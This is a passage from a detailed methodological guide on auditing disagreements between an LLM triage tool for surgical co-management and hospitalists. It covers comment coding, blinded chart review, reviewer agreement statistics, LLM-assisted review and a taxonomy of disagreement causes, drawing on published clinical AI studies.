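Four of the reasons, covering 73 cases, are operational, so the hospitalist could decline the flag without disputing the tool's assessment of the patient's medical history. Rewording the medical criteria would not help with these cases, but better data on where patients are going and who looks after them might. The ten outpatient changes also show why the log needs a time for each answer. If the operation changed on the day of surgery, the tool could not have had that information the day before, and a hospitalist who gave the change as a reason must have answered later, with newer information.

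"Insufficient complexity" is harder to interpret. One hospitalist might use it for a patient whose only qualifying condition is mild hypertension, which would suggest the criteria are too broad. Another might use it after missing a patient's atrial fibrillation. The published breakdown also combines Affirmative flags with the 40 borderline Maybe cases, but an auditor should tabulate the reasons separately for each label.

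### Grouping comments automatically

Larger hospitals may have too many comments to code by hand. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, used software to group physicians' comments about an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes from recordings of visits. The software converted each comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar meanings, and grouped the comments whose lists were most alike. The researchers labelled each group by hand and also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, summarise it.

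On the first run, the software left 148 of the 467 comments ungrouped as noise, although many described safety problems. The researchers then removed the groups irrelevant to safety, such as praise and sentence fragments, and ran the software again. This time it sorted all 390 remaining comments into eight groups. The largest, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

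The manual and automated summaries mostly identified the same themes. However, GPT-4o listed fabricated details as a theme in four of the eight groups, while the manual summaries came close to this only once, with a remark about treatment plans that included issues nobody had discussed. Either the researchers had overlooked a serious kind of error or the model had overgeneralised from a few comments, and only a count of the individual comments could show which.

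The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It appears to come mainly from one sleep specialist who left a lot of feedback, so it is weak evidence that the scribe does worse in that specialty. Limiting each physician to ten comments did not eliminate the group. With only 14 hospitalists using SCM Navigator, one prolific commenter could distort the results in the same way, so an audit should report the number of physicians as well as the number of comments for each reason.

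Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had two physicians and GPT-4 each summarise 3,919 override comments on eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians for completeness, at 3.4 out of 5 against 2.7, and about the same for accuracy. One alert recommended treatment to prevent blood clots, and clinicians had overridden it with comments that the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. GPT-4 interpreted the word correctly, but one physician took it to mean an outpatient clinic and the other left the reason out.

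GPT-4's output was sometimes too vague to be useful. One of its categories was "specific medical circumstances", which gives a hospital nothing to correct. By contrast, one human summary described an alert that had miscalculated the due date of a blood test. Asking the model for specific faults, with the original comments listed under each, would probably help.

Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these studies may understate what automated coding can do now. But a hospital still has to check it against human coding. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three LLMs coded students' survey answers and fully agreed on 58.9% of them. According to the paper, such agreement shows that the coding is reliable, meaning repeatable, but not that it is valid, since several models can share the same misreading. A hospital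 could have two people code 100 comments, calculate kappa between their agreed codes and the LLM's, and read every mismatch before letting the LLM code the rest.

### What a comment can establish

A comment records the reason a clinician gave, which may not describe the case correctly. Aaron and colleagues found no fault in 45 of the 120 rules they investigated, even though each had at least ten comments. An angry tone doesn't mean a comment is unfounded, however. One clinician responded to an alert with "you are stupid", and the rule was in fact malfunctioning.

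Some reasons are easy to verify. If a hospitalist writes that the patient is going to intensive care, the bed records will show whether that happened. But "not complex enough" is a judgement, so checking it means reading the chart. Wang and colleagues read the charts of a sample of these patients and found that some physicians had overlooked a condition that met the criteria.

A comment can also be a rationalisation, a reason the clinician constructs after deciding on other grounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in staffing may partly explain why hospitalists disagreed about complexity. A hospitalist with a full list might sincerely write that a patient is not complex enough, but might have accepted the same patient on a quieter day. Even careful coding would not reveal this, but comparing the reasons with the team's workload on each day might.

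A lack of comments is not evidence that a tool works well. In the study by Dai and colleagues, 415 of the 470 physicians left no written feedback on individual notes, and some may have corrected errors without reporting them.

Sometimes the auditor has to ask clinicians why they disagree with the tool. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Group interviews with staff pointed to several causes, including the end of the organisation's universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. If one reason suddenly becomes more common among declined flags, a short conversation with the hospitalists that week may explain it faster than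 another round of coding.

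## Reviewing the patient's chart

Checking a reason such as "not complex enough" requires a chart review, in which a clinician reads the patient's record in a structured way to judge what the right decision was. The tool's label can influence reviewers just as it can influence the clinicians they check. Reviewers can also be biased by knowing how the patient fared afterwards, which they can often see in the record but the first clinician could not. Most steps of a good review protocol guard against one of these problems.

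### Writing the question and fixing the cut-off

For SCM Navigator, it helps reviewers to ask separately whether the patient met the written eligibility criteria and whether the patient needed co-management, because "Who was right?" is too vague. A fit 50-year-old with mild hypertension meets the criteria but may not need a hospitalist. A dialysis patient may need one despite meeting none of the criteria in the tool's instructions. The hospital should write down both questions and the rule for choosing cases before anyone opens a chart.

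The next step is to set an information cut-off and disregard anything added to the chart after it. Wang and colleagues set theirs at triage, the day before surgery. Their reviewers based each assessment only on the clinical information available by then, because that was all the tool and the hospitalist had.

Cutting off the chart at the time of the decision protects against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Suppose a hospitalist declines a patient with hypertension and prediabetes, and two days after the operation the patient needs oxygen. A reviewer who knows this will search the chart for warnings and will probably find some, such as an old smoking history, that few physicians would have acted on beforehand. Hindsight bias can also make a careless decision look sound if the patient went home without trouble.

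Several of the case examples that Wang and colleagues publish mention later events, including a new need for oxygen and a surgical team's request for a consultation. The reviewers therefore knew the outcome by the time they classified those cases. They may still have kept to the cut-off and mentioned later events only because they also had to explain why some patients ended up needing the service. A safer order is to judge the decision from the shortened chart, save that judgement, and only then open the rest.

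The way an auditor picks cases can also reveal the outcome. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 declined patients whom the co-management team later saw and 15 whom it did not. A reviewer who knows which group a chart came from knows part of what happened, so the auditor should shuffle the charts from both groups together.

Reviewers told to ignore later entries may still be influenced by them, so it is better to give reviewers a copy of the record as it stood at the cut-off. Staff who prepare the copy should filter entries by filing time, since a note dated Monday may contain text added on Thursday. Problem lists need particular care because an EHR normally displays the current version. Heart failure diagnosed after the operation would look as if it had been on the list all along.

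If the hospitalist answered some hours after the tool ran, the reviewer has two cut-offs to work with, one for each. The reviewer can judge the case on the information available at the earlier cut-off, then read what arrived before the later one and judge again. At Stanford, this would matter for the ten operations that became outpatient procedures on the day of surgery.

### The abstraction form

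An abstraction form makes the reviewer copy out the relevant facts before giving a verdict. One for SCM Navigator might look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Each eligibility criterion | Present, absent or not documented, with a quotation and its date |
| Source of each finding | Anaesthesia note, medication list or elsewhere in the chart |
| Other serious conditions | Anything relevant that the tool's instructions omit, such as dialysis |
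| Planned destination | Ward, intensive care or home the same day, as recorded before the cut-off |
| Meets the criteria | Affirmative, Maybe or Negative |
| Needs co-management | A five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" |
| Confidence | A rating for each verdict |
| Exposure | Whether the reviewer knew the patient, or saw the tool's label, the first decision or the outcome |

The source of each finding matters because the LLM reads only the anaesthesia note and the medication list, while the hospitalist can open the whole chart. If atrial fibrillation appears only in a cardiologist's letter, the patient met the criteria but the LLM's input did not include the diagnosis.

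Reviewers can also resolve disagreements more easily when they separate facts from judgments. If they disagree about whether the chart mentions a stroke, they can settle it quickly by rereading the chart. Rereading will not help if they agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the patient needed a hospitalist.

### Hiding the tool's output and the first decision

SCM Navigator writes its label and explanation into the chart, so the review copy must leave them out, along with the hospitalist's answer and comment. A reviewer who knows that every chart comes from a declined flag will still know both answers before opening it. Mixing in cases where the tool and the hospitalist agreed prevents this and shows how often reviewers would overturn an agreement.

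In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious kind of alert. The panel rated 92% of the LLM's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about following the advice to be unjustified. The panel may well have been right, but anchoring could account for some of the result because its members had to read the advice to judge the clinicians' responses.

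Wang and colleagues describe their study as unblinded but do not say what their chart reviewers could see. The reviewers must have known both the LLM's and the physician's answers at some point, because they could not otherwise have assigned categories such as "LLM error" and "physician error". It is unclear whether they judged eligibility before learning those answers.

The reviewers' independence from the developers is also unclear. Three of the study's authors labelled the 232 development cases, and the paper describes the later review of disagreements only as physician-led. Even careful reviewers have an interest in finding that a tool's apparent errors were the physicians' fault if they helped to build it. At least one reviewer should come from outside the development team.

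The style of an answer can reveal how it was produced, even when the auditor has tried to hide this from reviewers. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested an LLM tool that searches patient records at Duke Health. Staff produced answers with and without the tool. Before physicians graded them, the researchers removed all names, moved every answer into the same template and shuffled the order. They also excluded participants who already knew the patients. The same exclusion would be useful at Stanford, where only 16 hospitalists do this work and a reviewer may well have treated the patient.

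Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, checked whether their blinding had worked. Physicians at two Nigerian clinics compared care plans that health workers had written before and after receiving LLM feedback, then tried to tell which was which. Those who made a guess were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance. The physicians also tended to judge the plan they read first more harshly. An auditor who shows reviewers the tool's explanation and the clinician's comment side by side should therefore randomise the order and ask reviewers to guess the source.

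### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

For the development cases at Stanford, two attending physicians and a medical student reviewed the charts together and discussed them until they agreed. This is quick, but whoever speaks first can anchor the others, and it doesn't show how often they would have disagreed if they had reviewed the charts separately. For the deployment cases, Wang and colleagues do not report how many physicians read each chart, whether they worked separately or how often they agreed.

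The Penda trial used a better procedure. Two members of the panel independently judged each reported treatment failure, then discussed any difference. If they still disagreed, a third member decided. A hospital can copy this procedure with two additions. It should save both original verdicts before the discussion, because they are the only evidence of how reliable the review is. It should also let the adjudicator conclude that competent clinicians would differ. Without that option, a real difference in practice gets recorded as an error by the tool or the hospitalist.

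### How often reviewers agree

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, an earlier study at Penda, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI tool. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of these visits. Although the raters had received video training and worked examples for every point on the rating scale, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained a clinically meaningful error. Abaluck and colleagues measured agreement between academic physicians who read the notes and the on-site physician who had examined the patient. Two academic physicians rated each case, so each judgement has two kappa values.

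| Judgement | Whose ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Error in history-taking | Two physicians reading the same record | 0.26 |
| Error in investigations | Two physicians reading the same record | 0.29 |
| Error in diagnosis | Two physicians reading the same record | 0.23 |
| Error in treatment | Two physicians reading the same record | 0.22 |
| Risk of short-term harm | Note reader and examining physician | 0.03 and 0.06 |
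| Risk of long-term harm | Note reader and examining physician | 0.28 and 0.32 |
| Severe loss of healthy life | Note reader and examining physician | 0.35 and 0.55 |

The Penda results imply that a second physician would have confirmed only about half of the diagnostic errors that the first one found. If two reviewers each mark an error in a share p of cases, the probability that one confirms an error the other found is p + kappa × (1 − p). The results imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, so with a kappa of 0.23 the probability is 0.33 + 0.23 × 0.67, or 0.48.

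Suppose one reviewer reads 30 declined flags and concludes that the hospitalist was wrong in 10. With the same reliability, a second reviewer would also find about 10 errors, but only about five would involve the same patients. The overall rate might stay about the same, but the list of cases would change, and the hospital uses that list to rewrite criteria or give feedback to its physicians. Even the rate depends on the two reviewers being equally strict, which an audit with one reviewer cannot test.

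Reviews of surgical triage may be more reliable than this, because a reviewer of SCM Navigator compares a chart with a short list of conditions, whereas the Penda raters came from many countries and judged the quality of whole visits. Clear definitions and a known answer probably help too. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) had physicians use a seven-part rubric to score LLM answers to rare cases with established diagnoses. The physicians' intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.80.

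Judging what care a patient needed requires two reviewers, but one is enough to record facts, such as whether the chart mentions diabetes, if someone spot-checks the work. A hospital that can't have two reviewers judge every case should have them both judge a random sample of at least a quarter, about the share in the Penda study, and publish their kappa, a measure of agreement, with the results.

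### Comparing chart verdicts with what happened to patients

Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong if the chart omits important information. Abaluck and colleagues tested this at the Nigerian clinics. Health workers saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician on site then examined and treated the same patient before rating both versions. For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the two plans from the written notes, the on-site physician's notes and the test results.

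| Effect of LLM assistance, in percentage points | Academic physicians, from the notes | On-site physicians, after examining the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plans rated the less harmful of the pair | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four effects were statistically significant in the academic physicians' ratings, but none were in the on-site physicians' ratings. The researchers had picked the 59 patients because the on-site physician saw serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans, so the figures do not describe typical patients. In the main sample, the on-site physicians rated both plans for 450 patients. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and LLM assistance reduced this by less than one percentage point.

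Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia give some support to the judgment of the physicians who examined the patients, since LLM assistance did not significantly improve the detection or treatment of these conditions. However, the researchers' reading of the cases suggests that the two groups of physicians differed mainly over uncontrolled hypertension, which those tests do not cover. The academic physicians saw more benefit in treating it. They may have better understood the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

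The two groups may also have applied different standards. The clinics' instructions to the LLM described hypertension as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of severe heart disease. Reviewers who know the general medical literature but not the local rules can fault a clinician for following those rules, which is a good reason to include the hospital's own criteria on the abstraction form.

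The Penda trial compared chart ratings with patients' outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most of the clinics' care, to work with or without an LLM tool. A panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the LLM group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the LLM group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate was of fewer failures with the LLM, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more.

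One explanation is that the panel rewarded better writing. Clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, which would make a note look more thorough whatever care the patient received. Agweyu and colleagues report removing the clinician's group from the summaries used to judge treatment failure, but they don't describe doing so for the review of notes. Recognising the LLM's style is unlikely to fully explain the panel's ratings, though. In the earlier Penda study, the raters did not know about the tool, yet they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Patients' own reports of recovery again did not differ significantly.

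Another possibility is that care improved, but by too little for the trial to detect. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The trial shows that a better chart rating is poor evidence of a better outcome, but it doesn't prove the chart reviewers wrong.

In surgical triage, the reviewer is at less of a disadvantage than in the Nigerian clinics, because the hospitalist also decides from the chart, usually before meeting the patient. A reviewer with a copy of that chart has nearly the same information, but neither can see a condition that nobody wrote down. For a sample of cases, the auditor could ask the surgeon or hospitalist who later looked after the patient whether the chart was accurate, and record the reply separately from the reviewers' verdicts.

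### Language models as chart reviewers

Double review is expensive, so a hospital may want an LLM to do some of the reading. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, check the answers that their record-search tool produced. GPT-4.1 split each answer into single claims and looked for support for each one in the chart. Across the answers for five patients, it passed 170 claims and flagged 17 as unsupported. People then checked all 187 claims and found that the 170 were supported, but so were 11 of the 17 flagged ones. In several of those 11 cases, the answer had correctly cited evidence in the chart that GPT-4.1 failed to find.

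This works quite well as a filter, because a person would have had to read only 17 claims instead of 187. However, five patients are too few to rule out an occasional false pass. An auditor should also be wary when an LLM reports that something is missing from a chart. If the LLM overlooked the atrial fibrillation that had justified a flag, an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the triage tool had made an error.

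Ajmal and colleagues found the opposite tendency. They gave four LLMs 142 answers that physicians had scored as failures, along with the correct diagnosis, and asked the models to score the answers. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, passed every answer it scored and also favoured its own answers over another model's. The difference from the Duke result probably comes from the task. Checking whether a statement appears in a chart is mostly search, but deciding whether clinical reasoning is sound takes judgement, and a fluent explanation can hide a wrong conclusion.

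An LLM and a clinician may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs whether chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions left out anything important, and compared their verdicts with clinicians'. When both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the LLM's was a missing list of symptoms that should make the woman stop and seek care.

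The most common cause of a false alarm was that the LLM required details the clinician considered inessential, and the most common cause of a miss was that it failed to detect the omission. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. DeLucia and colleagues studied chatbot answers rather than charts, and they used one of the three LLMs they were testing to classify the reasons for disagreement, so the exact percentages may not apply to an audit. But to find out why a disagreement arose, an auditor needs the correct reason as well as the correct verdict.

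The earlier Penda study had more favourable results. GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, rated the same visits as the physicians. On errors in history-taking, their agreement with a physician had kappas of 0.28 and 0.31, slightly above the 0.26 between two physicians. Agreement between physicians is an easy standard to beat, because a consistent rater will tend to agree with an erratic one more often than two erratic raters agree with each other.

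The AI tool's benefit was also larger in the LLMs' ratings. The tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 12.7% according to the physicians'. The LLMs may have rated more consistently, since random rating mistakes shrink a measured difference. Alternatively, their ratings may have been biased toward notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. A hospital can avoid this possible bias by choosing a reviewing model from a different developer than the triage tool's.

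A hospital should test a current model, which is likely to do better than these, on charts that physicians have already adjudicated.

### Dividing the work

On this evidence, an LLM should search the chart and clinicians should judge it. The LLM receives the copy of the record that ends at the cut-off and returns the relevant passages, with their dates, for each item on the abstraction form. It gives no verdict, because that would anchor the reviewer. A simple program can confirm that each quotation matches the record word for word. The clinician reads the passages and also searches the chart for any item where the LLM found nothing.

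Two clinicians then decide independently whether the patient met the criteria and needed the service, and a third resolves any disagreement. In a random sample of cases, one of the two should work without the LLM's extracts, to show what the LLM tends to miss. Gao and colleagues add their adjudicated cases to a growing test set. An LLM judge rechecks the tool's answers to those cases periodically and whenever the model or its instructions change, and clinicians review every new use of the tool.

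The LLM tool could save considerable time. In the Duke trial, staff took an average of 9.7 minutes to complete a chart-based task without the tool and 6.0 minutes with it, and their answers were no less accurate by the trial's criterion. At those speeds, reviewing each of Stanford's 222 disagreements twice would take about 72 hours without the tool and 45 hours with it, not counting adjudication or the agreed cases mixed in. Spread over six months, that is two to three hours a week. If that is still too much, having two clinicians review a random half of the disagreements is better than having one clinician review them all.

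## Deciding what caused a disagreement

A chart review can show that a patient needed the service, but not why the tool and the clinician gave different answers. Suppose SCM Navigator gives a patient with atrial fibrillation a Negative rating and the hospitalist answers Yes. The LLM may have missed the diagnosis in the anaesthesia note, or the anaesthetist may never have written it down. Reviewers would side with the hospitalist either way, but the hospital would have to fix the software in the first case and the note in the second.

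An auditor can tell possible causes of a disagreement apart by going through the case again with one thing corrected, such as an incomplete anaesthesia note, and asking whether the answer would have changed.

### Eight causes and their tests

A cause applies if the answer to its question is yes.

| Cause | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording mistake | Would the clinician have given a different answer in a written sentence? | The hospitalist clicks Yes by accident |
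| Event after the decision | Would the clinician have answered differently if the later event had not happened? | The surgeon changes the operation to an outpatient procedure that morning |
| Process problem | Would the answers have matched under different staffing, scheduling or routing, or with clearer administrative records? | The patient is going to intensive care |
| Model error | Would a perfect reader of the same note under the same rules have answered differently? | The LLM overlooks diabetes in the note |
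| Missing or late input | Would that reader have answered differently with the whole chart as it stood when the tool ran? | Only a cardiologist's letter mentions atrial fibrillation |
| Criteria gap | Would that reader have answered differently under clinically adequate rules? | The rules omit dialysis |
| Clinician oversight | Would the clinician have answered differently after seeing the relevant passage? | The hospitalist misses insulin on the medication list |
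| Practice variation | Would another competent clinician with the same facts have answered differently? | Hospitalists differ over mild hypertension |

Two reviewers can approximate a perfect reader by separately applying the tool's instructions, exactly as written, to the same documents the tool was given. They have to follow even instructions that seem unwise. For example, SCM Navigator's instructions forbid inference, so a reviewer who finds the blood thinner apixaban on the medication list but no mention of atrial fibrillation must answer Negative. A physician might guess the diagnosis, but the LLM was right not to. If the reviewers choose different labels because the wording allows both, the fault is in the criteria.

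To distinguish a late input from a later event, the auditor needs to know whether the fact existed when the tool ran. Suppose the tool runs on Monday for an operation on Tuesday. If the surgeon had already decided to send the patient home the same day, but staff didn't update the schedule until Tuesday, the tool had a late input. If the surgeon decided on Tuesday, the decision was a later event that no data feed could have captured on Monday. Wang and colleagues attribute their ten outpatient changes to unreliable data, but by this test the changes are later events because they happened on the day of surgery.

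Process problems often cause missing inputs, so both codes can apply to the same disagreement. "Missing input" describes what the tool lacked in that case, while "process problem" describes the failure in routine that caused it, such as anaesthetists leaving cardiac history out of short notes.

A clinician's oversight and practice variation can look identical in the chart. A hospitalist who declines a patient with atrial fibrillation may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and considered it harmless. Often only the hospitalist can say which happened, so the auditor should ask within days, before the hospitalist forgets the case.

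### The order of the tests

It is best to begin with the tests that need only facts and leave those that need clinical judgement until last:

1. Check the clinician's answer. Confirm that the clinician meant it, then set aside later events and anything to do with wards, staffing or physician groups.
2. Check the tool's answer. Apply the perfect-reader test to the same documents, then to the whole chart, then to the whole chart under corrected rules.
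3. Show the clinician any relevant passage they may have missed.
4. If the corrected answers still differ, ask whether competent clinicians would disagree about this patient.

Many cases will end at the first step. Without judging how ill a patient is, reviewers can establish that the co-management team doesn't work in intensive care.

The auditor considers practice variation last because it is otherwise a convenient label for anything they can't explain. Using that label should require evidence, such as two blinded reviewers who agreed on the facts but still reached different verdicts. If the chart contains too little information to determine the cause, the right code is "undetermined".

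Suppose that, for the patient with atrial fibrillation, the hospitalist confirms the Yes, nothing changed after triage, and the patient is going to an orthopaedic ward. Two reviewers apply the instructions to the anaesthesia note and medication list and also reach Negative, so the LLM made no error. With the whole chart, they find the diagnosis in a cardiologist's letter and reach Affirmative, so the cause of the disagreement is a missing input.

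### Coding several causes at once

An auditor who stops at the first cause can lead the hospital to make a repair that does not correct the error. For example, a patient's kidney disease may be the only reason for co-management, and only a kidney specialist's letter may mention it. If the tool never reads the letter and its rules also omit kidney disease, the hospital has to fix both problems to correct the error.

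Suppose a patient on dialysis also has diabetes, which the LLM overlooked in the note. Either correction would have produced a flag, so the auditor should test the corrections separately and together, and record whether each would have been enough by itself.

Using several codes can also settle arguments over a single label. In three Stanford cases, a hospitalist answered Yes for a patient whom the tool had correctly excluded because an outside physician group was responsible. Wang and colleagues call these physician errors in their results but attribute them to the workflow's structure in their discussion. Both descriptions may be right, since the hospitalist probably overlooked the outside-group label, which may have been easy to miss.

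Wang and colleagues write that five declined patients had complexity that was "not apparent at triage", but a supplementary table lists the same five under physician practice style. These explanations are hard to reconcile. If the complexity appeared later, the hospitalist's decision to decline was reasonable at the time. If the decision reflected practice style, another hospitalist would have accepted the patient from the same chart. Reviewers could test which explanation fits by judging the chart as it stood at triage.

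A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the totals will exceed the number of cases unless the hospital chooses one main cause for each. The hospital should set the rule for choosing before anyone sees the results. The simplest rule is to use the cause identified by the first test in the sequence that gives a yes.

### Comparing SCM Navigator's criteria with its prompt

A criteria gap can arise either because the clinicians never thought of a condition or because they listed it but someone left it out when turning the list into a prompt, the written instructions the LLM receives. Wang and colleagues publish both their table of clinical criteria and the prompt, but they do not compare them. The differences below come from comparing the two documents and are not findings of the Stanford study.

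| Condition | Criteria table | Prompt | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease or dialysis | Listed | Not named | Negative if nothing else qualifies |
| Well-controlled hypertension | Covered by hypertension | Affirmative under one rule, Maybe under another | The LLM has to choose |
| Sleep apnoea, COPD, recent asthma attacks, long-term steroid use | Each has its own entry | Count only towards three or more conditions, for a Maybe | Negative for a patient with just one or two |
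| Cognitive impairment | Listed with dementia | Only dementia appears | Negative for milder impairment |
| Irregular heart rhythm | Any | Only serious kinds | Fewer flags |
| Tamoxifen after breast cancer | Covered by cancer treatment | Could fit an Affirmative or a Maybe rule | The LLM has to choose |
| Heart failure | Listed | Listed beside "chronic metabolic syndrome (CMY)" | Possible flags for patients with no heart disease |

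The last entry may be a garbled reference to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Metabolic syndrome is a different condition, a combination of problems such as obesity and raised blood sugar.

Some of these differences may be deliberate. It is unclear from the table whether one condition is enough for a flag, and the developers refined the prompt on past cases, so they may have decided that sleep apnoea alone did not justify a consultation. Kidney disease is harder to explain this way, because it does not appear by name in the prompt, even among the borderline conditions.

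Faults in the prompt can look like the model's errors. Suppose the anaesthesia note includes "on dialysis" but the tool answered Negative. A reviewer who checks only the criteria table would naturally conclude that the LLM missed it. Checking the prompt would show that the LLM did as instructed, so replacing it with a better one would not help.

Contradictory rules in the prompt can make the LLM appear erratic. For example, it may rate one patient with well-controlled hypertension Affirmative and the next Maybe because each label follows a different rule.

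Wang and colleagues attribute two of the 19 apparent false negatives to the LLM because the note clearly documented a qualifying condition. They don't report whether the reviewers checked the table or the prompt for that condition, so either case could instead be a fault of translation. Omitting kidney disease probably affects few patients, since most people on dialysis also have hypertension or diabetes, and the prompt includes both. Sleep apnoea without any other listed condition is much more common. A hospital can find most such faults before deployment by running one invented chart per criterion through the tool.

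### Counts from two other studies

Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, tested SCRIBE, a system in which an LLM reads years of clinical notes to determine whether and when a patient's lung cancer returned. They used a cancer registry as the reference standard. A computer scientist and a trained analyst reviewed 39 false negatives, 30 from runs on outpatient visit summaries and nine from runs on inpatient progress notes.

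| Category in the study | Cases | Share | Closest of the eight causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No available documentation | 16 | 41% | Missing or late input |
| Model error | 15 | 38% | Model error |
| Instruction boundary | 6 | 15% | Criteria gap |
| Design choice | 2 | 5% | Criteria gap |

In the instruction-boundary cases, a scan looked suspicious but the notes lacked the confirmation that the instructions required, so the LLM followed its rules. The two design-choice cases arose because the system grouped several signs of recurrence and dated them too early.

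Hoelzle and colleagues attribute 24 of the 39 misses to documentation gaps and prompt definitions rather than the model. The developers also wrote the instructions and designed the grouping, so the eight misses attributed to prompt definitions could be counted against the system. That would raise its share of the misses from 38% to 59%.

The model-error count may be too high. For the 12 model errors in the visit summaries, the published breakdown lists evidence only in other kinds of document, such as progress notes and operative reports. If the summaries didn't contain that evidence, even a perfect reader of them would have missed the recurrence, and the cause would be a missing input.

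Hoelzle and colleagues also reviewed 134 apparent false positives. They attributed 64 (48%) to registry errors, 38 (28%) to model errors, and 32 (24%) to "study limitation", which again included limits in the prompt. A thoracic radiologist checked the 96 cases that were not clear model errors, using scans where available. Nobody checked scans for the false negatives, so the study could show more reliably that the registry had omitted a real recurrence than that it had recorded one that never happened.

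An older study of breast cancer treatment in China sorted far more disagreements. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 physicians with an AI system built on Chinese guidelines, data and expert experience. Three physicians independently made four treatment decisions for each of 531 patients, which gave 6,372 decisions. The physician and the AI differed on 1,265 of them (20%).

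Han and colleagues attribute 862 of these disagreements (68%) to different treatment strategies and 126 (10%) to physicians missing or misreading information. In the other 277 (22%), the physician had misjudged whether their answer matched the AI's. This error is closest to a recording mistake. One case is an example of the clinician-oversight test in practice. A physician had advised against chemotherapy but reread the case after seeing that the AI's advice was different. They found cancer in a lymph node that they had overlooked and changed their decision.

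None of the three categories is for errors by the AI, so reviewers can't use them to identify such errors. Yet in a separate analysis, the AI's recommendations departed from the guidelines in 159 of the 6,372 comparisons. Some of those departures are presumably among the 862 differences in strategy, along with cases in which either treatment was reasonable.

The study also shows how common practice variation can be. All three physicians agreed on only 64.2% of decisions. When three people don't all agree, at most one of the three pairs does, so the average pair of physicians agreed on no more than 64.2% + 35.8%/3, or about 76%, of decisions. Physicians agreed with the AI on 80%. The comparison may favor the AI if it sometimes offered several first-choice treatments, any of which counted as a match. Even so, a 20% disagreement rate isn't evidence that the tool is faulty when physicians disagree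 with each other at least as often.

### Disagreements created by the answer format

A recording mistake can be a misclick, but it can also happen because the form has no way to express what the clinician or the tool recommended. Tests of consumer chatbots show how much this can matter.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The tool had to answer with one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the reference standard. This figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

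In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording and the answer format but kept the medical facts the same. Results for the four emergencies changed considerably.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
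|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Single letter | 21% |

Two of the six LLMs also converted the free-text answers into letters. They gave a C, for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, to every answer they scored as too low. In the case of ketoacidosis without test results, no single letter can represent the LLMs' typical advice, which was to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

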